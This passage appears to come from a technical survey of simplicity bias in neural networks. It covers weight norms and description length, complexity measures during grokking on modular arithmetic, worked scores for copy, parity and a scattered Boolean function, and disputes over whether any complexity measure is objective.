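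Even a small change to the architecture can affect how many weights a network needs to compute parity and how easily it learns to do so. A two-layer ReLU network can compute the parity of seven bits with seven hidden units that all receive the same sum and differ only in their thresholds. This takes 49 nonzero first-layer weights, all equal to 1. Mingard's network needs 448 nonzero first-layer weights because its biases cannot be chosen freely. When Mingard trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks on the same tasks, they also learned parities of many bits more easily than the network with restricted biases did.

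These theorems therefore support different versions of the claim that networks prefer simple functions. A preference for small norms would favour short programs in one architecture, small smooth circuits in another and short DNFs in a third. Mingard concludes that "no single, universal complexity ranking exists across all learning systems".

### Norms of trained networks

Musat's conversion from weights to programs works for any network of the right kind, not just the one with the smallest norm. A trained network with a small norm would therefore compute a function that has a short program. The function might also have a short program when the norm is large, because other weights with a smaller norm might compute the same function.

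The guarantee is usually weak for networks of realistic size. If a network has a million nonzero weights, the leading term of the bound is at least 20 million bits, whereas listing the CIFAR-10 training labels takes only 166,000 bits. Finer precision weakens the bound further. With δ = 0.01, for example, a squared norm of 2 allows up to 20,000 nonzero weights.

With fine precision, a small L2 norm also doesn't imply few connections. Dividing a ReLU unit's bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights by 10 and using 100 copies of the result gives the same function and the same total squared norm as the original unit, but with 100 times as many nonzero weights.

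Training also has no general way to reach the minimum. An algorithm that always found the smallest norm for a looped transformer would estimate Kolmogorov complexity closely enough to repeat the contradiction in the first section. The shortest DNF can be computed, but finding it is NP-hard. Musat proves that the best solution under weight decay compresses the data almost optimally. This holds only for increasingly complex tasks, and the strength of the penalty must match the length of the best description, which nobody knows in advance. The proof does not cover training dynamics.

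Mingard directly measured the gap between trained and minimum norms. The experiments used seven-bit functions and a random walk through the restricted network's weights that favoured settings with few training errors. An exhaustive search found the shortest DNF that fitted the same training data. Without weight decay, the norm stayed high and almost constant across target parities of one to seven bits. With weight decay, it fell sharply, and accuracy on parities of up to four bits came close to that of the exhaustive search. On the four-bit parity, the network found the shortest DNF. Weight decay did not help with parities of more than four bits.

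These results are good evidence that penalizing the norm can lead to short formulas when they exist. However, the reported penalty strength of 0.01 seems too weak to have produced these results. At that strength, adding a nonzero weight would make the walk only about 1% less likely to accept a step, so the actual penalty was probably stronger.

The shortest formula that fits the training data can also be wrong on other inputs. Suppose the target is the parity of four bits and the training data are the eight inputs that begin with 0. The shortest DNF that fits them is the parity of the last three bits, which takes 12 literals instead of the target's 32 and is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. Mingard uses this example to explain why more training data lowered the network's accuracy on the parity of all seven bits.

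There is some evidence that gradient descent finds short formulas in less restricted networks. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) trained networks on DNFs in which each variable appears at most once. The hidden units aligned with the clauses, although many other networks would have fitted the training data perfectly.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) found that penalizing the weight norm led away from short descriptions on tasks that need counting or memory. The experiments started with small recurrent networks that perfectly predicted the next symbol in strings from a formal language, such as correctly matched parentheses. A genetic algorithm then made random changes to the networks and kept those that scored best. The score combined the fit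 to the training data with one of three penalties: the number of bits needed to describe the network, the sum of absolute weights (L1) or the sum of squared weights (L2). A fourth version had no penalty, only a limit on description length.

For matched parentheses, the starting network took 113 bits to describe. The table gives the description length after the search and how far the test loss was above the best possible value.

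| Penalty | Bits, free architecture | Excess test loss | Bits, fixed architecture | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 113 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 259 | 1.1% |
| L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 408 | 1.2% |
| None, with length limit | 353 | 15.1% | 355 | 1.3% |

The norm penalties allowed the networks to overfit with small but complicated weights. Abudy and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code, while the smaller number 1117/50,000 has a long one. In principle, a single tiny weight could store a whole dataset in its digits. Musat's theorem assumes fixed precision, which rules this out, so Abudy and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict it.

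The first penalty minimises description length directly, so the test losses in the table are a fairer comparison than the description lengths. The differences in test loss are large when the search can add units and connections, but small when it can change only the weights and biases. Abudy and colleagues also trained three of the perfect networks by gradient descent, and the networks' test loss rose with L1, L2 or no penalty. They could not try the description-length penalty there because it is not differentiable. Earlier, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied a single formal language in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* and likewise found that the correct network was an optimum of the description-length objective but not of the L1 or L2 objectives.

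## Several measures followed through delayed generalization

Most of the experiments so far compare different networks at the end of training, where differences in size or training settings can explain a correlation as easily as complexity can. Another approach is to follow a single network as it changes from memorising its examples to computing a general rule. On some small tasks, these stages are thousands of training steps apart, a delay that Power and colleagues described in 2022 and called grokking.

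The usual task is arithmetic modulo a prime. Modulo 97, numbers wrap round after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13, and 1 ÷ 2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size. It trains on perhaps 30% of all possible questions and soon gets them all right, while its accuracy on the rest stays low. Much later, often suddenly, its accuracy on the rest climbs to nearly 100%.

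Training accuracy is 100% both before and after this climb. So, unlike the low region counts that Qi and colleagues found, a fall in complexity at that point can't come from a failure to fit the data. But the training loss can keep falling as the network's predictions become more confident, and that alone can change measures that depend on the scale of the outputs.

### Effective degree and compressed size

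Zhang and colleagues tracked effective degree, their polynomial score, as a network learned division modulo 97 from 30% of the data. The score rose while the network memorised, peaked around when validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) dropped, and then fell. The weight norm rose throughout, so shrinking weights are unlikely to explain the fall. Sharpness either fell early or fluctuated.

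Effective degree requires lines between inputs, but there is nothing between the symbols "3" and "50". Zhang and colleagues instead draw the lines between the vectors that represent the symbols inside the network. Training moves these vectors, so the score can fall because they are arranged more conveniently, even if the later layers are no simpler.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file could hold a network's weights. They trained transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random starts. They replaced the weight matrices with low-rank approximations where that saved space, rounded the numbers, and compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. They searched for the rank and rounding that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less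 than 1.

The file size peaked when the network had memorized its examples and fell as the network generalized. Without weight decay or any other penalty, the size stayed high and the network never generalized.

Some of this fall comes from how the networks were trained. The main results use networks trained with weight decay, random noise on the weights and a direct penalty on the entropy of the singular values. The noise encourages low precision and the entropy penalty encourages low rank, and the compression method exploits both. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights but skipped the low-rank step, complexity no longer clearly rose and fell on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. The compressed size of the raw weights barely changed during training, because most of the file was noise.

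The tolerance is also generous, since a loss change of 1 can lower the probability a network gives the right answer from 100% to 37%, although the pattern was similar at other tolerances. A program for addition modulo 113 takes one line, but even the smallest files were too large for a standard generalization bound to guarantee anything.

### Linear regions near the data

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, counted region boundaries close to data points. In most experiments they took 25 random perpendicular directions around each point, stepped 0.005 both ways along each, and counted the neurons that were on at some of the resulting 50 points and off at others. The count usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall always began before the delayed improvement.

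In most of these experiments, the improvement was in robustness, not ordinary test accuracy. Image classifiers whose test accuracy had already levelled off became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the images. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to become more robust after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on altered images as on clean ones. Delayed generalization itself occurred in a digit classifier whose initial weights were multiplied by eight, and in a transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer used GELU, so its linear regions are only approximate.

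Most of the runs used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the general cause of the second fall. A late fall also occurred in networks that memorised random labels, where there is no rule to discover. Many of the boundaries gather around the decision boundary instead of disappearing, so the function becomes simpler near the data and more complex elsewhere.

*Grokking as Compression* (2023) tracks the linear mapping number, a related measure that also works for smooth activations. In fully connected networks trained with weight decay, this number fell steadily between memorization and generalization on addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and the exclusive-or of five-bit numbers.

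Patel and Montúfar prove an upper bound on their version of local complexity that depends on the ranks of the weight matrices. Region counts and rank are therefore partly linked, so when both fall, they are not independent evidence.

### Rank before, with and after generalization

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked the effective rank of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition.

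| Training data | Weight decay | Generalization | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None during the run | Stayed high |
| 30% | 1.0 | Late and sudden | Fell at the same time |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Fell |
| 90% | None | Early | Fell from the start of training |

The last row shows that low rank does not require weight decay. The network in that row also had a much larger weight norm than the one that grokked, so a network can have low rank without a small norm.

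*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) disputes the timing. Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps and measured the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector. In the networks that learned addition fastest, the rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90%, and about 7 at the end of training. The rank typically took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the network had taken to generalize.

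This lag is less striking than it sounds, because Truong defines the settling time as the first step after generalization at which 90% of the remaining fall is complete. The lag therefore can't be negative, and even a network that had done almost all its compression before generalizing would have one. The share of the total fall that was complete at generalization is more informative. It was 87% in a transformer without layer normalization, 66% in a fully connected network, and 25% in the same transformer with layer normalization. Rank and accuracy may therefore change together in some architectures and not in others, although these shares come from only a few random starts.

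In some of Truong's runs, the rank did not track accuracy. At one setting of the weight norm, test accuracy levelled off near 99% while the rank stayed at about 42. In other runs, the rank stayed at about 22 after generalization, then fell to about 4 much later, as the weight norm roughly doubled.

Representations can change earlier than weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly the last hidden layer's values spread over different directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one-layer transformers on three modular tasks, the entropy fell below about 0.61 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. The lead would be shorter with the 90% threshold used in the embedding study. The entropy also fell in fully connected networks that never generalized,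 so a fall does not guarantee generalization.

### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay can cause grokking and can also lower rank, so grokking and lower rank may occur together without either causing the other. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studied models trained to match brackets or translate commands into actions. When the models generalized, the largest singular values of an attention matrix were still close together. They separated long afterwards, and in one bracket-matching run the matrix was almost exactly rank 1 by step 20,000. Without weight decay, they stayed close together. The paper attributes the separation to continued weight decay after grokking.

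Separating the two influences requires runs that have weight decay but do not grok. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes six. It uses a gap between singular values to measure whether a network's weight updates concentrate on a few directions. This gap shrank in all 12 runs that grokked, in only one of the six with weight decay that did not grok, and in none of 12 runs on the same operations without weight decay. Weight decay alone was therefore usually not enough to shrink the gap. However, the gap describes the path of training, not the complexity of the function at any point on it.

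| Source | Measure | During memorisation | Timing of the fall | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Effective degree | Rises | With the drop in validation loss | Movement of the symbols' vectors |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Compressed size of weights | Rises | With generalization | Penalties on rank and precision |
| Humayun and colleagues | Regions near data | Rises | Starts before the improvement | Also falls with random labels |
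| *Grokking as Compression* | Linear mapping number | – | Before generalization | Possibly weight decay |
| Yunis and colleagues | Rank of weight matrices | High | With generalization | Weight decay, amount of data |
| Truong | Rank of embedding | High | Partly before, partly long after | Layer normalization, weight norm |
| Truong and colleagues | Entropy of representations | High | Before generalization | Also falls without generalization |
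| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | Rank of an attention matrix | High | Long after generalization | Weight decay |

### Short programs that look complex

Modular arithmetic is simple in that a very short program can compute it, but by several other measures it is about as complex as a function can be. The table therefore does not show eight views of a single change from a complicated function to a simple one.

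A network learning addition modulo 97 becomes slightly more sensitive to its input symbols as its answers go from random to correct. Changing one number in the sum always changes the correct answer, but would change random answers only 96 times out of 97.

Frequency hardly changes either. In a 97 × 97 grid with a 1 wherever two numbers add up to a chosen answer and a 0 everywhere else, all the component waves have equal magnitude. The grid's Fourier score, as Teney and colleagues define it, is about 34, compared with about 37 for a grid with the same number of 1s in random places.

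The Lempel-Ziv score depends on the operation. Each row of the addition table is the previous row shifted by one place, so the table's 9,409 answers split into 193 phrases, compared with about 4,000 for random answers. In the division table, with one divisor per row, no pair of neighbouring answers repeats, so every phrase after the first row is two answers long, which gives 4,705 phrases. By this score, a network that learns addition becomes far simpler, while one that learns division ends up more complex than a table of random answers.

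Rank can fall because these tasks have a compact solution. According to Truong and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. Each circle takes two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so a network that uses five circles needs only about ten. The number x can have the angle 2πwx/97 for any whole number w from 1 to 96, and a small w suits the task no better than a large one. The weights can therefore have low rank while the function has high frequency. On a circle, numbers with similar angles give answers with similar angles, which could explain why effective degree falls along lines between the vectors even though the table of answers is no smoother.

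### Changing a measure directly

Watching a network grok gives limited evidence about causes. Each run usually has one transition, so any quantity that changes once at about the right time will seem connected to it. The arithmetic networks have only a few layers, most results come from ten or fewer random starts, and the studies use different tasks and thresholds. A lead of 1,000 steps in one study and a lag of 17,000 in another do not establish which measure changes first.

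*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other kinds of model and suggests a mechanism. Among solutions that fit the data, complicated ones may be easier to reach from typical starting points than simple ones, so a learner that favours both low error and low complexity finds the complicated ones first. The paper assumes that simpler solutions generalize better. Testing that requires changing a measure's value and seeing whether the timing of generalization changes.

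Truong and colleagues mixed representations during training, which kept the representations' entropy from falling. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average, although the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of the unmodified runs, the delay grew to 8,304 steps and the evidence was much stronger. This makes weight norm an unlikely explanation for the delay. However, mixing also scrambles the information that the output layer receives, which could slow learning regardless of its effect on entropy.

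Truong's embedding study instead held the weight norm at a fixed value throughout training. Larger norms delayed generalization, and the rank correlation between the norm and the time of generalization was 0.90 for multiplication and 0.85 for addition. The norm had no clear effect on when the embedding's rank stopped falling, with correlations of only 0.18 and 0.29.

Penalties on rank are a third kind of intervention. The networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained with their entropy penalty all grokked, but so did those with weight decay alone. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) reports that a rank penalty can speed up and extend the fall in rank, particularly when training data are scarce. It also cautions that a fall in rank before generalization does not establish a causal link, and that the results need testing with more random starts. Low rank is not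 necessary for generalization on these tasks, since the random-walk network in *The Grokked Illusion* generalized with high rank.

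## Three Boolean functions ranked by every measure

Modular addition has a very short program but scores as complicated on several other measures. Functions of seven bits can show the same conflict, and they are small enough to score by hand. Consider three of them:

- Copy outputs the first bit.
- Parity outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones.
- The scattered function outputs 1 on eight arbitrary inputs and 0 on the other 120. No two of the eight differ in just one bit.

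The eight inputs used here are at positions 5, 18, 27, 53, 72, 94, 99 and 120 in the truth table, counting from 0 to 127. In every row of the table below, a lower score means a simpler function.

| Measure | Copy | Parity | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | 21 | 91 | 63 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 7 | 0.875 |
| Generalization complexity | 0.43 | 1 | 0.25 |
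| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Literals in the shortest DNF | 1 | 448 | 56 |
| Lowest possible rank of a first layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States of an automaton | 3 | 2 | At most 25 |
| Characters of Python code | 4 | 15 | 29 |

Each function is the simplest by at least one measure in the table. The table leaves out Jacobian norms and region counts because they depend on how a particular network behaves between the Boolean inputs.

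### Lempel-Ziv phrases

Copy's truth table is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. It splits into three phrases: a single 0, the other zeros with the first 1, and the remaining ones. The reversed table also splits into three phrases, so Copy's score is 7 × 3 = 21.

Parity's table begins 0110100110010110. Its first eight phrases are

0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 010010 · 110011,

and five more follow, with lengths of 14, 12, 28, 24 and 23 bits. The 13 lengths add up to 128. Reading the table backwards flips all seven bits of every input, which reverses every output but leaves the pattern of repeats the same. The backward count is therefore also 13, and the score is 7 × 13 = 91.

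The scattered function's string splits into nine phrases, with lengths of 1, 5, 6, 7, 18, 17, 38, 8 and 28 bits. Reading the string backwards also gives nine phrases, so the score is 63. This is lower than parity's score because a single phrase can cover a long run of zeros.

A typical random table of this size has 21 or 22 phrases and scores about 150. The highest score Mingard and colleagues saw among 10⁸ random tables was 179. Their learning experiments included targets with scores from 31.5 to 143.5. Parity's score of 91 is near the middle of that range, so by LZ score it is moderately complex.

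The score doesn't reflect a simple pattern in parity's table. The second half is the first half with every bit flipped, and the same is true within each half, each quarter and so on. The Lempel-Ziv method can't use this pattern because it copies earlier runs of bits without flipping them.

This matters less as the table grows. Parity has 7 phrases with four input bits, 9 with five, 11 with six and 13 with seven, so each extra bit adds only two. With five bits, parity looks random because it has about as many phrases as a random table. With seven, it looks moderately complex. If the pattern continues, parity of 20 bits looks extremely simple, with 39 phrases compared with about 50,000 for a random table of that size.

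### Entropy and sensitivity

The scattered function outputs 1 on one sixteenth of its inputs, so its entropy is (1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.093, or about 0.34. Copy and parity each output 1 on 64 inputs, which is half of them, so each has the maximum entropy of 1.

Copy has an average sensitivity of 1, and parity has the maximum, 7. In the scattered function, flipping any of the seven bits in any of the eight special inputs changes the output, which gives 56 sensitive flips. The reverse flips, from the neighbours back to the special inputs, add another 56. The average over all 128 inputs is therefore 112/128 = 0.875, slightly below copy's.

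The scattered function scores low on both measures mainly because it is nearly constant, equal to 0 on all but 6% of inputs. Neither measure reflects how hard it is to specify those inputs.

The eight special inputs could instead be the multiples of 18 from 0 to 126. In these inputs, bits four to six repeat bits one to three and the last bit is 0, so no two differ in only one bit. The rule would be much simpler, yet the entropy and average sensitivity would stay the same. The LZ score would fall from 63 to 31.5.

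The critical sample ratio is 1 for both copy and parity, because it counts an input whether one flip changes the output or all seven do. For the scattered function, it counts the eight special inputs and their 50 distinct neighbours, which gives 58/128, or 0.45.

Generalization complexity is the fraction of one-bit changes that alter the output plus the fraction of two-bit changes that do. The total is 1/7 + 6/21 = 0.43 for copy, 0.125 + 0.121 = 0.25 for the scattered function, and 1 + 0 = 1 for parity. A random function has an expected score of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so this measure can't distinguish parity from a random function.

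Franco built eight-bit functions that score even higher, about 1.1 on average, by mixing patches of parity with patches of its opposite. Networks with 1 to 45 hidden units predicted these functions correctly on only 45–49% of new inputs, slightly worse than guessing.

### Degree, formulas and programs

Copy has Fourier degree 1, while parity and the scattered function both have degree 7. The scattered function has degree 7 because seven of its special inputs have an even number of ones and one has an odd number. Their contributions to the seven-bit parity would cancel only if the split were four and four. Degree therefore gives the same score to parity, which consists entirely of a seven-bit interaction, and to the scattered function, which has less than 1% of its Fourier weight on that interaction.

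In the DNF row, parity needs 64 × 7 = 448 literals and the scattered function needs 8 × 7 = 56. A clause with fewer than seven literals is true on at least two neighbouring inputs, and neither function outputs 1 on two neighbours, so each needs a separate seven-literal clause for every 1 in its truth table. No seven-bit function needs a longer DNF than parity, but a circuit for parity needs only 24 gates.

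The lowest possible first-layer rank is 1 for all three functions, as it is for every Boolean function that isn't constant. For parity, every hidden unit can receive the sum of the bits. For any other function, the units can give the bits weights of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that they all receive the position n, and suitable thresholds can then reproduce any truth table. The rank that training reaches may still be informative, but it describes the network rather than the function.

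An automaton reads the bits one at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. Parity needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". Copying the first bit takes three, a starting state and one for each value of that bit. A straightforward automaton for the scattered function has 25 states. This is the only row in which parity is simpler than copy. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that automata and circuits can rank functions in opposite orders. For example, full parity needs fewer automaton states than the parity of a few chosen bits, but is harder for a circuit to compute.

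In Python, a widely used programming language, one can write the three functions as follows:

- Copy: `n>63`
- Parity: `n.bit_count()%2`
- Scattered: `n in(5,18,27,53,72,94,99,120)`

Character counts depend on the language, and Python happens to have a built-in command for counting ones. But for most scattered functions, a program in any language must be long enough to specify the inputs. There are about 1.4 × 10¹² ways to choose eight inputs out of 128, or about 2⁴⁰. Roughly a fifth of these choices contain no neighbours, which leaves about 2³⁸ scattered functions. There are fewer than 2³⁷ programs shorter than 37 bits, so fewer than half of the scattered functions can have a program that short. The function whose special inputs are the multiples of 18 is an exception, because `n%18<1` is enough to compute it.

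### Correlations over functions that networks produce

Despite these disagreements, published comparisons find that the measures largely agree. Those comparisons, however, used functions computed by networks with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all five of their measures correlate in their sample of 10⁸ weight settings. Bhattamishra and colleagues used 200,000 transformers and LSTMs with seven input bits, and report significant correlations between sensitivity, entropy, critical sample ratio and the size of a Boolean expression. Teney and colleagues also used random networks when they found that frequency, polynomial and compression scores agree.

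Samples like these range from constant functions, which score lowest on every measure, to irregular ones, which score high on all of them. This is enough to produce a strong correlation between the measures. Functions like parity, which are regular but sensitive, rarely appear.

For comparison, one can calculate some correlations over all 2¹²⁸ functions. Picking one at random amounts to choosing each output by a coin flip. Whether one pair of inputs has different outputs is then uncorrelated with whether any other pair does. Average sensitivity counts disagreements among the 448 pairs of neighbouring inputs. Entropy depends on the number of disagreements among all 8,128 pairs, and the relationship is close to linear for almost every function. The correlation between the two measures is therefore about

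$$\sqrt{\frac{448}{8128}} \approx 0.23.$$

The two terms of generalization complexity depend on entirely different pairs, so their correlation is exactly zero.

These figures show that a high correlation between the measures depends partly on which functions are chosen and is not guaranteed by their definitions. They don't show how the measures compare on structured functions, because nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ functions look random.

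In a five-bit example from Mingard and colleagues, one function has the truth table 1001 repeated eight times, so it outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. It didn't appear once in a sample of 10⁸ random networks, even though its LZ score is 20, the same as for the table 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth bit.

Random networks are suitable for describing the functions that networks usually produce, but sampling them is a poor way to find out which measure the networks' bias follows, because the bias has already removed many of the functions that would distinguish the measures.

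The choice of training targets can cause a similar problem. Valle Pérez and colleagues took most of their targets from random networks too. Mingard and colleagues made many of theirs by placing a chosen number of ones at random positions in the table. As they note, this heavily favours functions with both low LZ scores and low entropy. Many of their simple targets are therefore much like the scattered function, and a network can do well on them by nearly always giving the same answer. For some other experiments, they repeated a short string to get targets with a low LZ score but high entropy.

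### Parity in learning experiments

Those other experiments also included parity, and used ten-layer tanh networks with σ_w = 1, the setting with the stronger simplicity bias. With five input bits and 16 of the 32 inputs used for training, the networks did worse on parity than random guessing. Mingard and colleagues say the network seems biased against it.

Whether this result supports a simplicity bias depends on the measure. A network biased towards short programs should succeed, because parity has a very short program and few other short programs would fit the same 16 labels, so the failure counts against that kind of bias. A network biased towards low LZ scores should perform at roughly chance, since five-bit parity has about as many phrases as a random table.

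A learner biased towards low sensitivity should do worse than chance on parity. When an input is missing from the training set but all its neighbours are in it, those neighbours have the opposite label, so giving the input their label is a mistake. With seven bits, this mistake removes 14 output-changing flips and lowers the average sensitivity from 7 to 7 − 14/128, or about 6.89. A learner that minimised sensitivity would therefore get most of the missing inputs wrong. Of the three measures, only average sensitivity explains why the networks did worse than guessing.

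The two repeated strings have the same LZ score, so the score can't explain why the networks learned to copy the fourth bit but did not generalize as well on the equality of the last two bits. Average sensitivity, which is 1 for the copying function and 2 for equality, can explain the difference.

On seven bits, by contrast, networks trained on 100 of the 128 inputs generalised well on both parity and the equality function. A learner that minimised sensitivity should have done even worse on parity here, because more of each missing input's neighbours are in the training set. A bias towards short programs or low LZ scores fits this result better, as parity's LZ score of 91 is now well below the 150 of a typical random table.

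So none of these measures accounts for both results on its own. The networks may be biased toward low sensitivity, but weakly enough that more data can overcome the bias. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the large training set may partly explain the success with seven bits. That experiment used 78% of the inputs for training, while the other used 50%, so the two differ in training share as well as number of bits. Training on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs would help separate these explanations.

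Average sensitivity also only partly predicts Franco's results for four-bit functions. Parity and its opposite have the highest sensitivity, and they took the longest to train and had the highest remaining training error, as their sensitivity would predict. But their accuracy on new inputs was 50%, while the lowest accuracy, 35%, was for the 96 functions with sensitivity just below the maximum. Those 96 functions are parity or its opposite with one output changed, or with the outputs of two neighbouring inputs changed. Franco gives the exception of parity and its opposite little weight because they are only two functions.

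The difficulty with parity is consistent with the probability-complexity bound, which allows a function with a short program to be rare, but it is evidence against the stronger idea that a function's probability closely follows the length of its shortest program. LSTMs, however, easily learn the parity of 40 bits, which is much more consistent with parity needing only a two-state automaton than with its maximal sensitivity.

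## Disputes over what makes a complexity measure valid

The parity function has a short program, a moderate LZ score and the highest possible sensitivity. No experiment can settle which of these measures reflects its real complexity, because the answer depends on what a measure is supposed to capture. Researchers disagree about whether simplicity can be objective, whether results on truth tables apply to real inputs, whether simplicity is a property of functions or of the programs that compute them, and whether a good measure has to predict generalization.

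### The choice of description language

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor a computer can run has a simplicity bias under some description language. Any probability distribution over functions gives a code in which a function with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. The functions a predictor favours therefore have short descriptions in its own code.

A learner can have a strong simplicity bias by its own complexity measure and still fail to learn a constant function. Let s be a fixed, random-looking truth table for a seven-bit function, and define the "masked" complexity of any table as the LZ complexity of the string that marks where it differs from s. The masked complexity of s is 7, the lowest possible, while that of the function that always outputs 0 is about 150. A learner biased towards low masked complexity would learn s from a few examples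 but do no better than chance on the constant function. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out this measure, because the constant that separates the two languages has to cover the 128 bits of s, which is as long as a whole truth table.

Some researchers hope to escape this relativity through Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all programs, weighting a program of n bits by about 2⁻ⁿ. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between this method and their networks, which can also represent nearly every function but strongly prefer simple ones, though Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much.

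One reason is that the method's guarantee depends on the weight given to each hypothesis, not on its simplicity. Suppose a predictor averages many hypotheses, giving hypothesis i a weight of w(i). It assigns the data at least w(i) times the probability that hypothesis i does, so its total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the data run. This bound holds whether the hypothesis got its weight for being short or for any other reason.

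Another reason is that no computable predictor can have the full guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the original argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence, yet a program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few more lines. A learning procedure that fits in a few kilobytes therefore fails on some sequence with a program of about the same size.

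Sterkenburg accepts that the match between random ReLU networks and LZ complexity is interesting, but argues that the match shows one particular bias, and that the useful question is which kinds of data this bias suits.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability fell with its complexity on all five of their measures. Defenders of the simplicity claim often cite this kind of robustness to argue that the result probably holds for whichever measure is right. The measures agree partly because of the functions that random networks happen to produce, which weakens this argument.

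A better reply is that Lempel and Ziv published their method in 1976, long before anyone used it to score networks. One can construct a masked score for any predictor after the fact, so it explains nothing. Because the LZ score was fixed in advance, it can fail, and it does for some networks. Teney and colleagues built networks from waves with random magnitudes, and these produced something close to white noise. The match is therefore a real finding about ReLU networks, although it doesn't make LZ complexity an objective measure of simplicity.

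### Evidence from real data

The other main reply is that networks and real data seem to share a bias under ordinary languages, which may be all the explanation needs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, start from the theorem that all learners are equally accurate on unseen inputs when one averages over every possible labelling. They point out that almost all of those labellings are incompressible, and prove that nothing can learn them. If n labels are random draws from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p has an average loss, in bits per label, of at least

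$$\log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c}{n}.$$

If a million two-class labels are random, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe has a loss of at least about 0.9 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried to well below the length of a uniform code, even after counting the bits for the network and the decompression program.

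Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether the shared bias extends beyond the data an architecture was designed for. They turned tables of data, such as advert clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well even though the images have no meaningful spatial structure. A generalization bound based on each network's compressed size came close to its test error, and they conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success.

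That conclusion depends heavily on the bound. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, examined the same kind of bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Compression gave the networks a large training error, which made up much of the bound. On both datasets, the bound's complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. A bound can therefore be close to the test error without showing that simplicity caused the network to generalize.

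In tests on language models, researchers define complexity without using a network. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probabilities as their complexity rose, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities. Training could account for this, since people write simple sequences more often than complicated ones.

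It can't account for a second result, that GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple ten-bit sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. Complexity here was the length of the repeating unit (1 for 000…, 2 for 0101…). Because this measure counts only repetitive sequences as simple, the result is evidence of a preference for repetition, not for short programs in general.

A shared preference for short programs also doesn't account for much of what makes an architecture suit a task. Li and colleagues found that shuffling the pixels of MNIST images in one fixed way raised a convolutional network's intrinsic dimension almost fivefold. The shuffle adds at most a constant to program length. The theory treats such constants as negligible, but they can be larger than everything a network has to learn from a dataset. An arbitrary shuffle of 784 pixels takes about 6,400 bits to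 specify, while Blier and Ollivier's prequential code used only 4,100 bits for all the training labels.

### Truth tables and the geometry of inputs

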